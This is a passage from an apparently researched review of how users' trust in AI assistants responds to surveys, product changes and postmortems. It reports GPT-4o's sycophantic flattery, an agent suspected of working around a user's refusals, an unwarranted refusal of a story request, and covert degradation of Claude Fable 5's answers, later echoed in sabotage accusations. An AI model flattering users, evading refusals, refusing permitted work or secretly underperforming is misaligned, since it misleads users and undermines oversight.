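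Manual approval is not good evidence of careful supervision either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most of these are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user might also approve nearly all of them. We would need to know how often users approve harmful requests to tell whether they are being careful or approving out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is plausible, since Anthropic's economic research found that people use the product for an average of 20 hours a week, but Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that removes most of the requests.

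That feature, auto mode, is now the default on several plans. Automatic approval will therefore be a weaker sign of trust, because some of the people using it will never have opened the settings.

### What people say and what they do

Reddit posts by AI users express more distrust than trust, while users of Claude Code approve almost everything it asks to do. These are different people using different products, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone acts against their stated views. Session logs allow a better comparison because they record the same person's words and actions. Tang and colleagues took part of their data from SWE-chat, a collection of these logs. They cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat in which developers pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns but interrupted the agent mid-task in only 5% of interactions.

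Much of this pushback is probably just how people steer an agent. A developer who writes "no, use the other file" may trust the agent as much as before. Counting complaints would then overstate how much trust users have lost, just as counting approvals would overstate how much they trust the agent.

The code that developers keep may be more revealing than either. In the same logs, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' final saved versions, so letting an agent write something was often not a decision to depend on it. The developers didn't necessarily distrust the rest, since programmers also rewrite much of their own code.

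## Surveys and interviews

Session logs show what people did with an AI system but rarely why. Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people for their reasons, although people may not know what changed their minds, and their answers depend on the wording of the questions.

### What developers see of their agents

Developers often trust AI agents even though they can't see everything the agents do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions and transparency. All the participants used AI agents. The researchers recruited them mainly through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be over-represented.

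Of the thirteen interviewees who gave a view on whether agents are transparent, six said no, three said partly and four said yes. Survey respondents were less critical, with 8.4% saying no, 62.6% partly and 27.1% yes. They chose from prepared options, whereas interviewees used their own words, so some respondents may have picked "partly" because it was an easy answer.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how agents behave, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third gave both answers. They may have been thinking of different aspects of agents' behaviour for each answer, since some interviewees understood an agent's output but not how it decided what to do or what happened to their data.

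Some interviewees trusted agents because of experience or safeguards. One had become more trusting as the tools matured, and three cited controlled environments or protections provided by their employer. Another said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." In the survey, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker because of experience or reputation, and 55.1% if safeguards limited risky actions.

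Such trust can be justified. If an agent can only change copies of files, a mistake its user doesn't notice will do little harm. But the user is then relying more on the safeguard than on the agent, and Yan's bug reports show that users can be wrong about what a safeguard covers. About a third of respondents (31.8%) watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. That makes sense only if they would have noticed its failures, so experience can be a weaker basis for trust than a safeguard.

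Users can also lose trust in an agent that seems to evade a refusal. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee suspected that it had found a way around the refusals. Agents often have legitimate alternatives, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was respecting the limits.

### Wanting transparency and using it

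In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents wanted more transparency about agents' activity, and 57.9% wanted lasting records of it. However, 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut back on reading an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information.

Of the 107 people, about 51 wanted more transparency and about 45 skipped the reasoning, so the two groups might not overlap at all. The figures therefore don't establish that developers ask for information and then ignore it. A developer could also reasonably want a complete record to consult when something goes wrong, without reading it every day.

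The answers also don't show that more transparency would change anyone's behaviour. It is easier to ask for a log in a survey than to read one. In the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 93% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people who received links never opened one. The two groups were different, but the contrast shows why stated preferences are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. A company could learn more by giving an activity log to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half caught a harmful action.

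### When an agent does the job without asking

People can object to what an agent did even when they think it did the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech try OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. None of the students had used it before. After each of five tasks, they rated how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

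| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without first showing it to the student, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what was most confusing or risky about the task. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent acted competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval.

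The students' task was to have the agent send an email, so in one sense they had authorised it to do so. One student admitted this but still expected a chance to review the message, in case they wanted to add or remove something. People may therefore ask an agent to send an email without meaning to approve whatever it writes.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that the students objected to unauthorised action rather than poor output. The written comments support this better than the trust ratings do. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the drop in trust may reflect a worse result. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways, so they can't separate the effect of an irreversible action from the effect of involving another person.

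The schedule task gives a clearer example of opacity. Eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this. The file did no harm, so a one-line notice might have prevented the complaint. But students also rated how well they understood beforehand what the agent would do, and these ratings did not differ reliably between tasks. With only 20 participants, the study is too small to show whether differences in transparency explain differences in trust.

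When asked which protections they wanted, 15 students chose better previews of actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. A preview shows the email itself, which a student can check more easily than an account of the agent's reasoning. But these students used the agent for less than an hour, and had not yet faced the repeated requests for approval that led some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees to approve requests without reading them.

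### After a false answer

Many people keep using a chatbot after it misleads them. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues use "banal deception" to mean false or misleading output from a system that does not intend to deceive. They surveyed 220 people in the UK and US who had encountered such output from ChatGPT. Afterwards, 54.1% continued to use ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

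The share of users who stop using ChatGPT after poor answers is probably higher than the survey found, because the researchers recruited only people who had used it in the past six months, which excluded anyone who had given up on it earlier. Many of the reported problems were also fairly mild. The most common was oversimplified answers, reported by 53.6% of respondents, while only 16.4% reported invented stories.

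The 12 respondents interviewed in January and February 2024 described more varied reactions. Four had lost trust after encountering errors or limitations. Others' trust had changed little, often because they had never expected perfect answers, and some trusted ChatGPT more because they had found it useful. Eight said they now used it less for the kind of task it had got wrong. One avoided tasks "where it's not doing great", as someone with calibrated trust would.

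Four interviewees said that accuracy and reliability influenced their trust in ChatGPT, and two said the same of clear explanations of its reasoning. Nine said that ChatGPT did not deceive people intentionally, and one of them explained, "I take it as incompetence." However, half the survey respondents held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading answers.

### Do people trust what they use, or use what they trust?

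For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the rest did, with averages of 3.43 and 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than those who said they did not or were unsure (3.06 against 3.35), though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The researchers did not test this understanding.

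Students also rated seven qualities of ChatGPT. Trust correlated most strongly with perceived expertise (0.55), followed by transparency (0.44), and less strongly with predictability (0.29). When Bouyzourn and Birch analysed all seven together, ratings of expertise and ethical compliance still predicted trust, but those of transparency (p = 0.12) and predictability (p = 0.76) did not reliably do so. In their abstract, they describe transparency as having a "secondary" effect, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

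Consistency may still matter despite the weak result for predictability. Students may take inconsistent answers as a sign of poor expertise, in which case the expertise rating would already reflect much of the effect on trust. In a follow-up interview, one student said, "If it gives more consistent answers, you can trust it better."

Another interviewee expected that she would lose less trust in ChatGPT when it made mistakes if she understood how it worked. This is compatible with the finding that students who said they understood how it worked trusted it less. Someone who knows that mistakes are likely may trust it less from the start, and so lose less trust when they happen.

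Bouyzourn and Birch acknowledge that good experiences may build trust, or that people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more. Suppose that half of 100 students rate their trust at 4, the other half rate it at 2, and nobody changes their mind. If 40 of the trusting students and 25 of the doubtful ones become frequent users, average trust will be 3.2 among frequent users and 2.6 among the others. This gap is slightly larger than the one in Edinburgh, even though use has no effect on trust in this example.

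A third factor could also produce the link. A student whose coursework suits ChatGPT may both use it more and get better answers from it.

Asking the same people more than once helps to separate these explanations. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) did this with programming students. After their first use, in a lecture, 49.3% said their trust had increased and 16.9% said it had fallen. Of those whose trust had increased, 48.6% reported a further increase after a longer project and 40.0% reported a decrease. Across all the students, increases were more common after first use and decreases after extended use. More use therefore does not always build trust, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that use caused the changes.

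### Have use and trust moved apart?

Stack Overflow's surveys suggest that developers' use of AI tools rose between 2024 and 2025 while their trust in the tools' accuracy fell. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their work and 46% distrusted it. The share who trusted it was 43% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Over the same year, the share of developers using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%.

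The size of the fall in trust is uncertain. Stack Overflow's announcement, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), reports a drop from 40% to 29%, which doesn't match the results page. The company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) notes that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option. Some developers who would once have chosen "somewhat trust" may have chosen the neutral option instead, without changing their minds.

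The 2025 survey also asked about frustrations with AI tools. The most common, at 66%, was answers that were "almost right, but not quite", while 16.3% found it hard to understand how or why the code worked. The survey didn't list answers that changed from one attempt to the next as an option, so it didn't measure how much this inconsistency bothered developers.

In 2026 the company replaced the question about accuracy with one about how much developers trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and 14,304 people answered it.

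| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a "huge increase" from 31% to 87%. The comparison is misleading because the 2025 and 2026 questions differ. A developer who somewhat distrusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025 could say in 2026, without changing her opinion, that she trusts output she can easily verify. That answer also implies a limit on her trust, since she depends less on the tool if she checks its work. Only 6.6% said they trusted AI with important work decisions.

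It is therefore unclear whether trust has recovered since 2025. Favourable attitudes towards AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then rose to 62% in 2026, but developers can like a tool that saves time and still doubt much of its output. Use has kept growing, with 31% of developers using AI agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users had favourable attitudes. As with the Edinburgh students, use may improve opinions, or people with good opinions may use the tools more.

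Use of AI tools can rise while trust in them falls. A developer can benefit from a tool that is often wrong if a quick test will show whether its code works. Such checks limit the harm an error can do, so use can spread to people who trust the tool less.

International figures also show more use than trust, but they don't show a trend. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The study surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). 46% were willing to trust AI systems (Jersey Finance, *Global Study*), and 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The first figure covers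 the public and the second only employees, so the gap does not show how many people use AI without trusting it.

### Worry about AI in general

People can be worried about AI and still trust a particular tool. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that about half of US adults used chatbots, up substantially from the summer of 2024, and that roughly one in four used them daily. Yet more adults expected AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. Majorities also thought AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk.

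People can hold these opinions without thinking that chatbots give wrong answers. An accountant might worry about losing her job to AI because it does her work well. Concern about personal information is closer to distrust of a product, but it is mainly about what companies will do with the data, not whether their chatbots are accurate.

Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed students about both their trust in ChatGPT and their views on AI's effect on society. Average trust was 3.55 out of 5 among students who thought the effect was mainly positive, 3.02 among those who saw both good and bad effects, and 3.10 among those who thought it was negative. Only ten students thought it was negative, so the survey could easily have missed a difference between them and those with mixed views.

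## Case reports: products that changed without notice

ChatGPT or Claude Code can change from one week to the next under the same name, but surveys treat each as a single product. Users who suspect a change usually have no way to check. In a few cases, the company later published what it had changed and when, so we can compare what users believed with what had happened. The complaints quoted in these cases are evidence that users were suspicious, but they don't show whether the suspicions were correct.

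### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributed the decline to three changes the company had made to the software around the models. The models themselves had not changed.

| Change | In effect | Days | What a user might have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
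| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Faster but less intelligent work |
| Fault that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Shorter messages and slightly worse code |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks. Longer thinking generally gives better results, but it takes more time and uses more of the customer's allowance. Some users had found that Claude Code thought for so long on high effort that it seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that users could change the setting, but most left it on medium.

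The second change was meant to save time and money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the agent can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of processed text, called a cache, to avoid reprocessing it with every message. After an hour without activity the cache has expired anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of it. A developer who returned after more than an hour away might therefore have found that the agent remembered its edits but not the reasons for them. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some customers' allowances ran out faster than expected.

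The third change added two sentences to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, so the new sentences limited its models to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and found that performance on one test was 3% lower with the new sentences in place.

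The faults looked random because they affected different people at different times. The caching bug affected only people who left a session idle for an hour, so one user might have met it every afternoon while a colleague on the same model never did. From 26 March to 7 April, a user could have had the first two problems at once. From 10 to 16 April, before the third problem began, an up-to-date copy had none of them. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the anger of some of Claude's heaviest users on 14 April, during this period. Users who were still suspicious that week had good reason to be, since nobody had told them that anything had gone wrong or been fixed.

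Anthropic also had trouble seeing the pattern, and says early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different versions from the public and that the company's tests were too narrow to catch a 3% drop. Two unrelated experiments also hid the caching bug, which took more than a week to find.

According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, wrote on 2 April that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Her figures suggested that the agent was reasoning less and had begun to edit files before reading enough of them. This is much stronger evidence than an anecdote, and the symptoms resemble those Anthropic later described. But she dated the decline from February, and the first of Anthropic's three changes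 came in March, so either the company's explanation is incomplete or she misjudged when the decline began.

Claude Code's decline made users see it as less reliable, and Anthropic's response then gave them reason to doubt the company's intent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic admitted the missteps after weeks of implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. During that time, some people accused the company of weakening Claude on purpose.

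Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. The facts it published are consistent with that, but the assurance doesn't cover settings, and the company had knowingly chosen a lower default effort level that was slightly less capable. A developer whose results got worse won't much care whether the cause was the model or a setting. Still, this was the one change that Anthropic had openly explained, so it is poor evidence of a secret plan. The other two changes look like ordinary mistakes.

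The company promised that more of its staff would use the same version as customers, and that it would run broad tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt. It also promised longer trials and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less intelligent. It reset every subscriber's usage limits and said it would explain product decisions on a dedicated X account.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

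A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update reached all users by Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

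VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. The cause lay in training, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

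GPT‑4o's sycophancy mainly damaged how users perceived the intent behind its answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A user whose business plan the model had called brilliant that week now had reason to discount the praise, and perhaps to question earlier praise as well.

People who did not notice the flattery may have trusted ChatGPT more. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and had no test for sycophancy at that stage, so its evidence favoured a version that deserved less trust.

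OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name.

### The launch of GPT-5

When GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, users unexpectedly lost the models they already used. TechRound lists eight that disappeared from ChatGPT that day, including GPT-4o. Users also could not see which model was answering them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) explains that GPT-5 combined a strong reasoning model with a faster, less capable one, and that a component called a router chose between them for each question.

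GPT-5's model router failed for part of the first day. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. People who judged the new model on those answers underestimated it and could not have known to try again a day later. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, called the launch "a product and trust crisis". Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to let paying users keep GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reports that users could switch the older models back on in their settings.

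Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used language models to classify the sentiment of Reddit posts before and after each major release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they studied. Complaints about forced upgrades, declining performance and inconsistent behaviour all became more common. After Claude 4, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points and the share of positive ones rose by 5.3, so people evidently don't object to every new model. These shifts reflect changes in who posted as well as in what people thought, and other events in the same weeks may have contributed.

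The removal of GPT-4o damaged perceived intent, and a better router could not have prevented that damage. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, often for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and another did not care whether the new model was smarter.

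Lai also found that posts using words such as "forced" were much more likely than others to demand rights or a say in the decision (51.6% against about 15%). But only 31 posts used such strong language, and complaining of being forced is already close to complaining about consent. The posts came from just 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt. A similar demand appears in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which classifies people's reasons for wanting GPT-4o back and has a category for the view that those who relied on the model deserved proper notice and respect.

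### Missing the old version

Some users grieved when their chatbots changed. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. One was the launch of GPT-5. The other was in February 2023, when Replika, an AI companion app, suddenly stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic roleplay. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

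Comparing the GPT-5 and Replika updates can't show whether advance notice made the change less upsetting for users. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and Replika had given no warning, but many Replika users also thought of the chatbot as a partner, and some took the update as a romantic rejection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, for both products, signs of poor mental health and a wish to have the old chatbot back were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

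*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same lead author, reports experimental results from 302 users of companion apps who were asked to imagine an update. Some imagined that it had made their companion better at understanding emotions and staying on topic. They agreed that this version was more capable, but they still scored higher on mourning for the original than people who imagined no change (21.4 against 13.9 on a 100-point scale). The difference is small and the update was imaginary, but the result suggests that people can feel a loss even when they think the product has improved.

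In another experiment, 320 users imagined either that their companion had turned cold or that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows their average mourning scores.

| | No way back | Could go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Nothing changed | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to return helped people who had lost something, but it did not remove the loss. Among people whose companion had not changed, it nearly doubled the score. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made these people wonder whether the update had changed something they couldn't see.

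Someone can miss GPT-4o and still believe GPT-5's answers, so grief is not the same as distrust. But a person who relies on a chatbot for comfort depends on it staying much the same, and the company can change it overnight. The standard definition of trust describes this vulnerability, which has little to do with whether the answers are correct.

Users may also be wrong about what they lost. Many said the models after GPT-4o had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, with no reliable difference. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at staying within safe limits when giving advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a child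 who was self-harming, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

If those scores are right, the model some people most wanted back was less trustworthy when it mattered most. The evidence is limited because the researchers used their own firm's software for the scoring and tested a small model outside ChatGPT. A change in rhythm or warmth could also matter a great deal to a user without affecting a score for empathy.

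### When nobody could find a decline

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* describes a popular theory that the model had learned from its training data that people do less in December. A developer seemed to confirm this by showing that the model gave shorter answers when told it was December than when told it was May. But DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he had used a statistical test unsuited to the data, and that the difference disappeared when a Harvard researcher ran a suitable one.

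Altman said at the time that OpenAI had not updated the model since November. In February 2024, he announced an improvement (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Users may therefore have been right that ChatGPT was lazy but wrong about when or why it became so.

In 2024, users also complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who said that the company had changed neither the model nor the system that ran it. Anthropic had also denied similar complaints earlier that year, after which some users said that performance was back to normal. Either chance or an unannounced fix could explain that recovery. A product can also get worse while its model stays the same, as Claude Code did in 2026, so a denial about the model doesn't settle whether the product changed.

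OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, was the most thorough of those that found no major fault. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how the team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the setup that customers used, traced individual complaints to the hardware involved and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. The team found several small problems, including slightly worse performance on some older machines and a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

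People had also changed how they used Codex. They were connecting it to more outside tools, and more sessions ran so long that the software had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made the agent less accurate. A developer who gives an agent harder work as she gets used to it may see more failures and conclude that the agent has gotten worse.

Even that search missed a fault, by one developer's own account. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer who writes as johnzfitch says that in January 2026 he traced the fault to a version of Codex released on 1 October, when complaints were still coming in. The complaints had begun about two weeks before that release, so the fault can't have started them.

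Random variation can make a product seem to have changed even when nothing is faulty. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) complained that recent Claude models had become preachy. Claude had refused to help with a story about aliens and religion, but it helped without objection when Grush repeated the prompts to the same model in a new conversation. This is good evidence that the model was inconsistent, but weak evidence that Claude had got worse. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern among users of AI companions. In one Reddit community, 22% of the discussions about models described a companion's personality drifting within what was supposed to be the same version.

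Chance alone could mislead many users into thinking an assistant has changed. Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of tasks, independently, and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. Users will usually see about two failures a week. But in any given week, about 43 in every 1,000 users will see five or more, and over 12 weeks about 41% will have at least one such week. Each of them could honestly report that the assistant had suddenly become much worse, even though its failure rate stayed the same.

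Now suppose the product does get worse, and fails on 13% of tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with an ordinary statistical test, one user would need to compare about 1,800 tasks from before the change with 1,800 from after, or about 90 weeks' work in each period. But the number of users with five or more failures in a week would rise from 43 in every 1,000 to about 108. A company that counts complaints should notice an increase like that, although publicity about a supposed decline could also make people complain more. A single complaint is weak evidence of a decline, even when the decline is real.

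### Notes, fixed versions and postmortems

Release notes would have helped most with deliberate changes. A developer who knew about the new length limits on 16 April could have suspected them when her results got worse. But companies can describe only what they know. A note on the caching change would have described one seemingly harmless deletion, and a note on the GPT-4o update would probably have mentioned a more intuitive personality. OpenAI has since committed to announcing even subtle updates and listing their known limitations, but it could not have listed the sycophancy because it did not know about it when it released the update.

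Users also have to notice the information and act on it, but most Claude Code users kept the lower effort setting after Anthropic explained it. Announcements can also mislead users. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that complaints about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 points when GPT-4o launched in 2024, largely because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most people could not yet use.

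Fixed versions provide more continuity. If a user can stay on the model she knows, what she has learned about where it fails remains useful. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition where possible, as OpenAI did after the protests over GPT-4o. However, the product around a fixed model can still change. Someone who stayed on Opus 4.6 throughout could still have encountered all three Claude Code problems. Old versions may also lack safety improvements, and companies eventually retire them. Protests resumed when OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it was withdrawing GPT-4o.

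Users can learn from a postmortem, a public account of what went wrong, which results to distrust. After Anthropic published its postmortem, a developer could recheck code that Claude Code wrote between 26 March and 10 April when she resumed work after a long break. Users can also learn that they had not imagined the problem. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". The amount of detail in a company's account also matters. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o thin, but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

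An explanation published afterwards comes too late for anyone who relied on the product in the meantime. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of a software consultancy, who noted that Anthropic's explanation appeared about seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident as well as an explanation afterwards. Even a notice that the company was looking into complaints would have given them a reason to check their work more carefully.

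Postmortems are least able to repair doubts about intent, because the company chooses what to include and outsiders usually can't verify what it says about its motives. A good explanation in April also can't undo the impression left in March, when users who were right heard that the fault was theirs. Nobody seems to have measured whether trust in Claude Code recovered after the report. OpenAI's critics on Reddit became less hostile after GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 was a new model rather than an explanation, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe the change as fewer complaints, not renewed enthusiasm.

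## Case report: hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 and the later accusations of sabotage

Anthropic attributed Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 to two mistakes and a setting it had announced. On 9 June, less than seven weeks after publishing that explanation, it released Claude Fable 5, which it had deliberately set up to give weaker answers to some requests without telling the users. It stopped hiding these limits within days. They are established fact, because Anthropic described them itself and apologised for hiding them. In November, developers accused newer Claude models of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied this, and nobody has established that the accusations are true.

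### What Anthropic limited in June

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards. If a request seemed to concern dangerous biology or cybersecurity, for example, Fable 5 passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

Anthropic treated requests about building advanced AI differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a new model. The limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as help with designing AI chips or with the systems that train large language models. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic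 would make it less effective. The company might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations as it ran (a technique called steering), or use extra training that changes few of the model's parameters.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the hidden version of the limits as a switch to a less capable model. The original card ruled that out, so a user who compared the answers with Fable 5's usual style would have been comparing output from the same model, performing less well.

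Anthropic had published the policy, but few users were likely to see it. The card ran to 319 pages, and the passage was on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the launch post left this category out. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Even users who read the passage could not tell whether a particular answer was affected.

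AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Ball added that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. The critics doubted Anthropic's intent, but few people doubted the model's ability. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, wrote around the same time that it outperformed nearly every other public model he had used.

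On 10 June, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible and admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It revised the system card the next day. The hidden limits probably lasted about two days. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, puts the reversal within 48 hours, and an Anthropic spokesperson later referred to Fable 5's "first two days". Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that all access to the model stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, so the hidden limits can't have lasted much more than three days.

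### Why Anthropic hid the limits

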